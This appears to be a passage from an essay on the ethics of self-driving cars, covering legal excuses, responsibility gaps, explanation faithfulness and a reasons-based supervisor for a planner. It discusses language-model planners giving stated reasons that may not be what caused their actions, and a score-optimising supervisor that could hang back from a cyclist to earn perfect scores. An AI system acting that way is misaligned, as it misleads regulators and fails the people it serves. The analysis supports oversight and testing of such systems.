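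The loss of everyday social pressure also gives regulators more to do. A cyclist can't embarrass a car's planning software the way they can embarrass a human driver, so it may take something like California's freeway ban to make a company change its cars.

### Excused drivers and planned choices

German criminal law distinguishes between justifying an act, which makes it lawful, and excusing the person who did it, which leaves the act unlawful. *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice* applies this distinction to the driver of a full school bus who suddenly faces an obstacle. A collision would kill everyone on board, so the driver deliberately runs over a pedestrian on the pavement. The law doesn't justify this, but it may excuse the driver.

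Someone who steers into a crowd to avoid a deadly obstacle acts unlawfully, but a court would not punish them for manslaughter, because the alternative was to sacrifice themselves. A driver who acts by reflex is unlikely to be prosecuted unless their own negligence caused the situation.

These excuses depend on the driver's situation. An engineer who programs the same manoeuvre is in no danger, so a company can hardly rely on the excuses or on the "agony of the moment" in English law.

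It may also be unclear who should answer for the programmed choice. In 2007, Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap, meaning that they could do wrong without anyone being responsible. Dombrovszki explains that nobody can meaningfully punish the machine, and that its programmers may be unable to predict what a learning system will do. Some may even have written their code for another product. The commander who deploys the weapon may know even less. Dombrovszki thinks the same gap exists for cars, and complains that philosophers try to solve it for cars but treat it as a reason to ban autonomous weapons.

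The gap seems narrower for cars, at least where a company sets the weights deliberately. The company can't predict a particular crash, but it has some idea from tests how often its cars will crash, and it decides to put them on the road anyway. Burri similarly calls it reckless for a programmer to hide that software is unpredictable. Arandjelović objects that the danger in Burri's example was foreseeable, so the example doesn't answer the argument about unforeseeable harm. He is right, but a carmaker that knows its software's weaknesses is in much the same position as Burri's programmer.

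In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) ask whether the law should set manufacturers' liability in a way that encourages the development of self-driving cars, and whether it may hold users liable for failing to watch the road and intervene. They doubt the second proposal because it would be unfair to blame someone for a death they had no real chance of preventing.

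In the scene with the child, the passenger would have a second or two to notice the danger, decide what to do and take control, possibly after an hour with nothing to do, so blaming the passenger would be unreasonable. A duty to take over is more defensible in a Level 3 car, if the car gives enough warning.

Owners could share the cost of a crash through compulsory insurance without being blamed for it. This would compensate an injured child's family, but the family may also want an explanation and an apology. Arandjelović argues that apologies and expressions of remorse, like punishment, make sense only for a being that can feel. If so, any apology or remorse would have to come from people at the company.

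Liability can also change how the car drives, even though responsibility is not written into its code. A manufacturer that has to pay for injuries to pedestrians has a financial reason to design the car to give more weight to the risk to pedestrians.

### Stated reasons and actual causes

An explanation of a decision is of limited use if it gives the wrong cause. Haidt argued that people often make up reasons after they have judged, and software that writes out its reasons might do something similar.

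An explicit cost function makes a planner's decisions easier to explain. An investigator who found the scores for braking in lane and for swerving in the car's log would know why it braked. The scores wouldn't justify the weights in the cost function, but they would be the scores the planner actually used.

Systems built on language models give explanations that sound more human. The Confucian system CPW-Drive, for example, produces remarks about wisdom and moderation. But its tests didn't show that this written reasoning determined its actions. The system could have copied the actions in its stored cases and produced suitable reasons alongside them.

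A more direct experiment would keep the traffic the same and change the reasoning. Suppose the model writes that the gap on the left is too small and, before it picks an action, a tester changes this to say there is plenty of room. If the car still never moves left, that sentence probably wasn't what kept it in its lane. If it does move left, written reasoning can influence the action, though other parts of the explanation may still have no effect. The tester could also change the scene. If the model writes that it is slowing down for a child on the pavement, the tester can remove the child and see whether the car still slows down.

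Even if a car's explanation is no more trustworthy than a human driver's, it is easier to check, because engineers can rerun the car's software on exactly the same situation and can't do that with a person. An explanation that misstates why the car acted needn't make it drive worse, but it can mislead the people who decide whether the car is safe or who was at fault. For example, a regulator might approve a car because its written reasons sound careful, without assessing how it drives.

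### Tracking people's reasons

On the theory of meaningful human control, a self-driving car may not need reasons of its own. The theory grew out of the debate over autonomous weapons, and Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out its foundations in 2018. Its tracking condition requires an automated system to respond to the reasons of the relevant people. A car meets this condition if it gives a cyclist more room when the cyclist has reason to want it, whether or not the car has reasons itself.

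Tracking probably wouldn't satisfy Purves and his colleagues, who object to their sociopathic soldier even though he responds to his commander's reasons. But unlike the demand for right reasons, tracking gives engineers something they can test. Engineers still have to find out whose reasons matter and what those reasons are.

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 experts, 12 from academia and 6 from industry, what a car should consider when planning a manoeuvre. They sorted the interview answers into thirteen categories of reasons, including safety, obeying the law, fairness, efficiency, reducing emissions and adapting to local customs. They also noted whose reasons these were, such as lawmakers' or passengers', and whether the reasons applied to moral norms, long-term plans, particular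 manoeuvres or moment-to-moment control.

The experts then watched a video of a car taking its passenger to an important meeting. The car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The opposite lane is empty, but double yellow lines prohibit crossing into it, and no safe passing zone is visible. Some experts predicted that the car would stay behind the cyclist because of its programming. Others thought the passenger would take control and pass the cyclist.

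Some experts also said what the car should do. Only one, a specialist in the law on automated vehicles, said it should stay behind the cyclist. Several said it should overtake, because holding up traffic also creates risks and a car close behind stresses cyclists. The interviewers had asked for predictions, though, so these were only the views that experts volunteered.

One expert gave safety as a reason to follow the cyclist, and another gave it as a reason to overtake. A planner that tracks the reason "safety" therefore still needs an estimate of which manoeuvre is safer.

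Suryana and colleagues derived three guidelines from the interviews. The car should always put safety first. It should be pragmatic when strict obedience to the law compromises comfort, efficiency or the environment, as long as safety is fully maintained. It should obey the law by default, with limited exceptions when the law conflicts with more important values.

The condition that safety be "fully maintained" is hard to apply because entering the opposite lane nearly always adds some risk, even when the lane looks empty. One expert observed that a car aiming for zero risk might never move. Somebody still has to decide how much added risk is acceptable to get the passenger to the meeting on time.

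### A supervisor for the planner

*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) implements the tracking condition in software. This software supervisor runs alongside an ordinary planner and scores how well the car's behaviour fits the reasons of three people, with each score starting at 1.

| Person | Reason | When the score starts to fall |
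|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | Cars should keep to their lane | The car crosses the centre line |
| Cyclist | Safety | The car comes within 8 metres |
| Cyclist | Comfort | The car has spent 5 seconds within 8 metres |
| Driver | Arriving quickly | The car has spent 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist |

The cyclist's overall score is the safety score multiplied by the comfort score. Past each limit, a score falls exponentially, losing about 18% with each additional second or metre, so it drops below 0.7 after roughly 1.8 seconds or metres. When any of the three people's scores falls below 0.7, the supervisor triggers a search for a new path.

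In a simulation without the supervisor, the car followed a cyclist, stopping and starting, and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. The driver's score fell to about zero and the cyclist's also declined, while the policymaker's stayed high. With the supervisor, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds. The planner then found a path through the opposite lane, and the car overtook the cyclist and reached its goal in 18 seconds. The cyclist's and policymaker's scores dropped during the manoeuvre, but all three scores then returned to 1.

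Gerdes and Thornton's soft constraints already allow a car to cross a line when something blocks its way. The supervisor adds a record of whose reason prompted the change. This record accurately explains what triggered the search, which was the low score, but not why the planner chose that particular path.

The supervisor also doesn't settle conflicts between people's reasons, as Suryana and colleagues acknowledge. By their formula, a car that passes two metres from the cyclist reduces the cyclist's safety score to about 0.30, well below the threshold. If the car stays close behind the cyclist, the driver's score is too low instead. To allow overtaking, the planner can temporarily reduce the penalty for entering a forbidden area. An engineer who programs it this way has already decided that the policymaker's reason can be overridden.

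The way the software measures reasons is also a problem. The driver's score falls only while the car is within 12 metres of the cyclist. If the car dropped back to 13 metres and stayed there, all three people's scores would be perfect, yet the passenger would be just as late for the meeting. This didn't happen in the simulation because the supervisor only checks the path and doesn't look for the highest scores. But Suryana and colleagues suggest that future versions could look for paths that best satisfy everyone's reasons, and such a version might well keep the car back to get a perfect score without serving the driver's reason.

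The scores also leave out anyone coming the other way, apart from the protection the policymaker's lane rule gives them. That omission would matter in the scene with the child. If engineers gave the child the same safety score as the cyclist, braking in lane would bring the car too close to the child, and swerving far enough over the centre line would make the policymaker's score too low. The supervisor could flag both paths with only a second or two left, and the planner would still need weights to choose between them.
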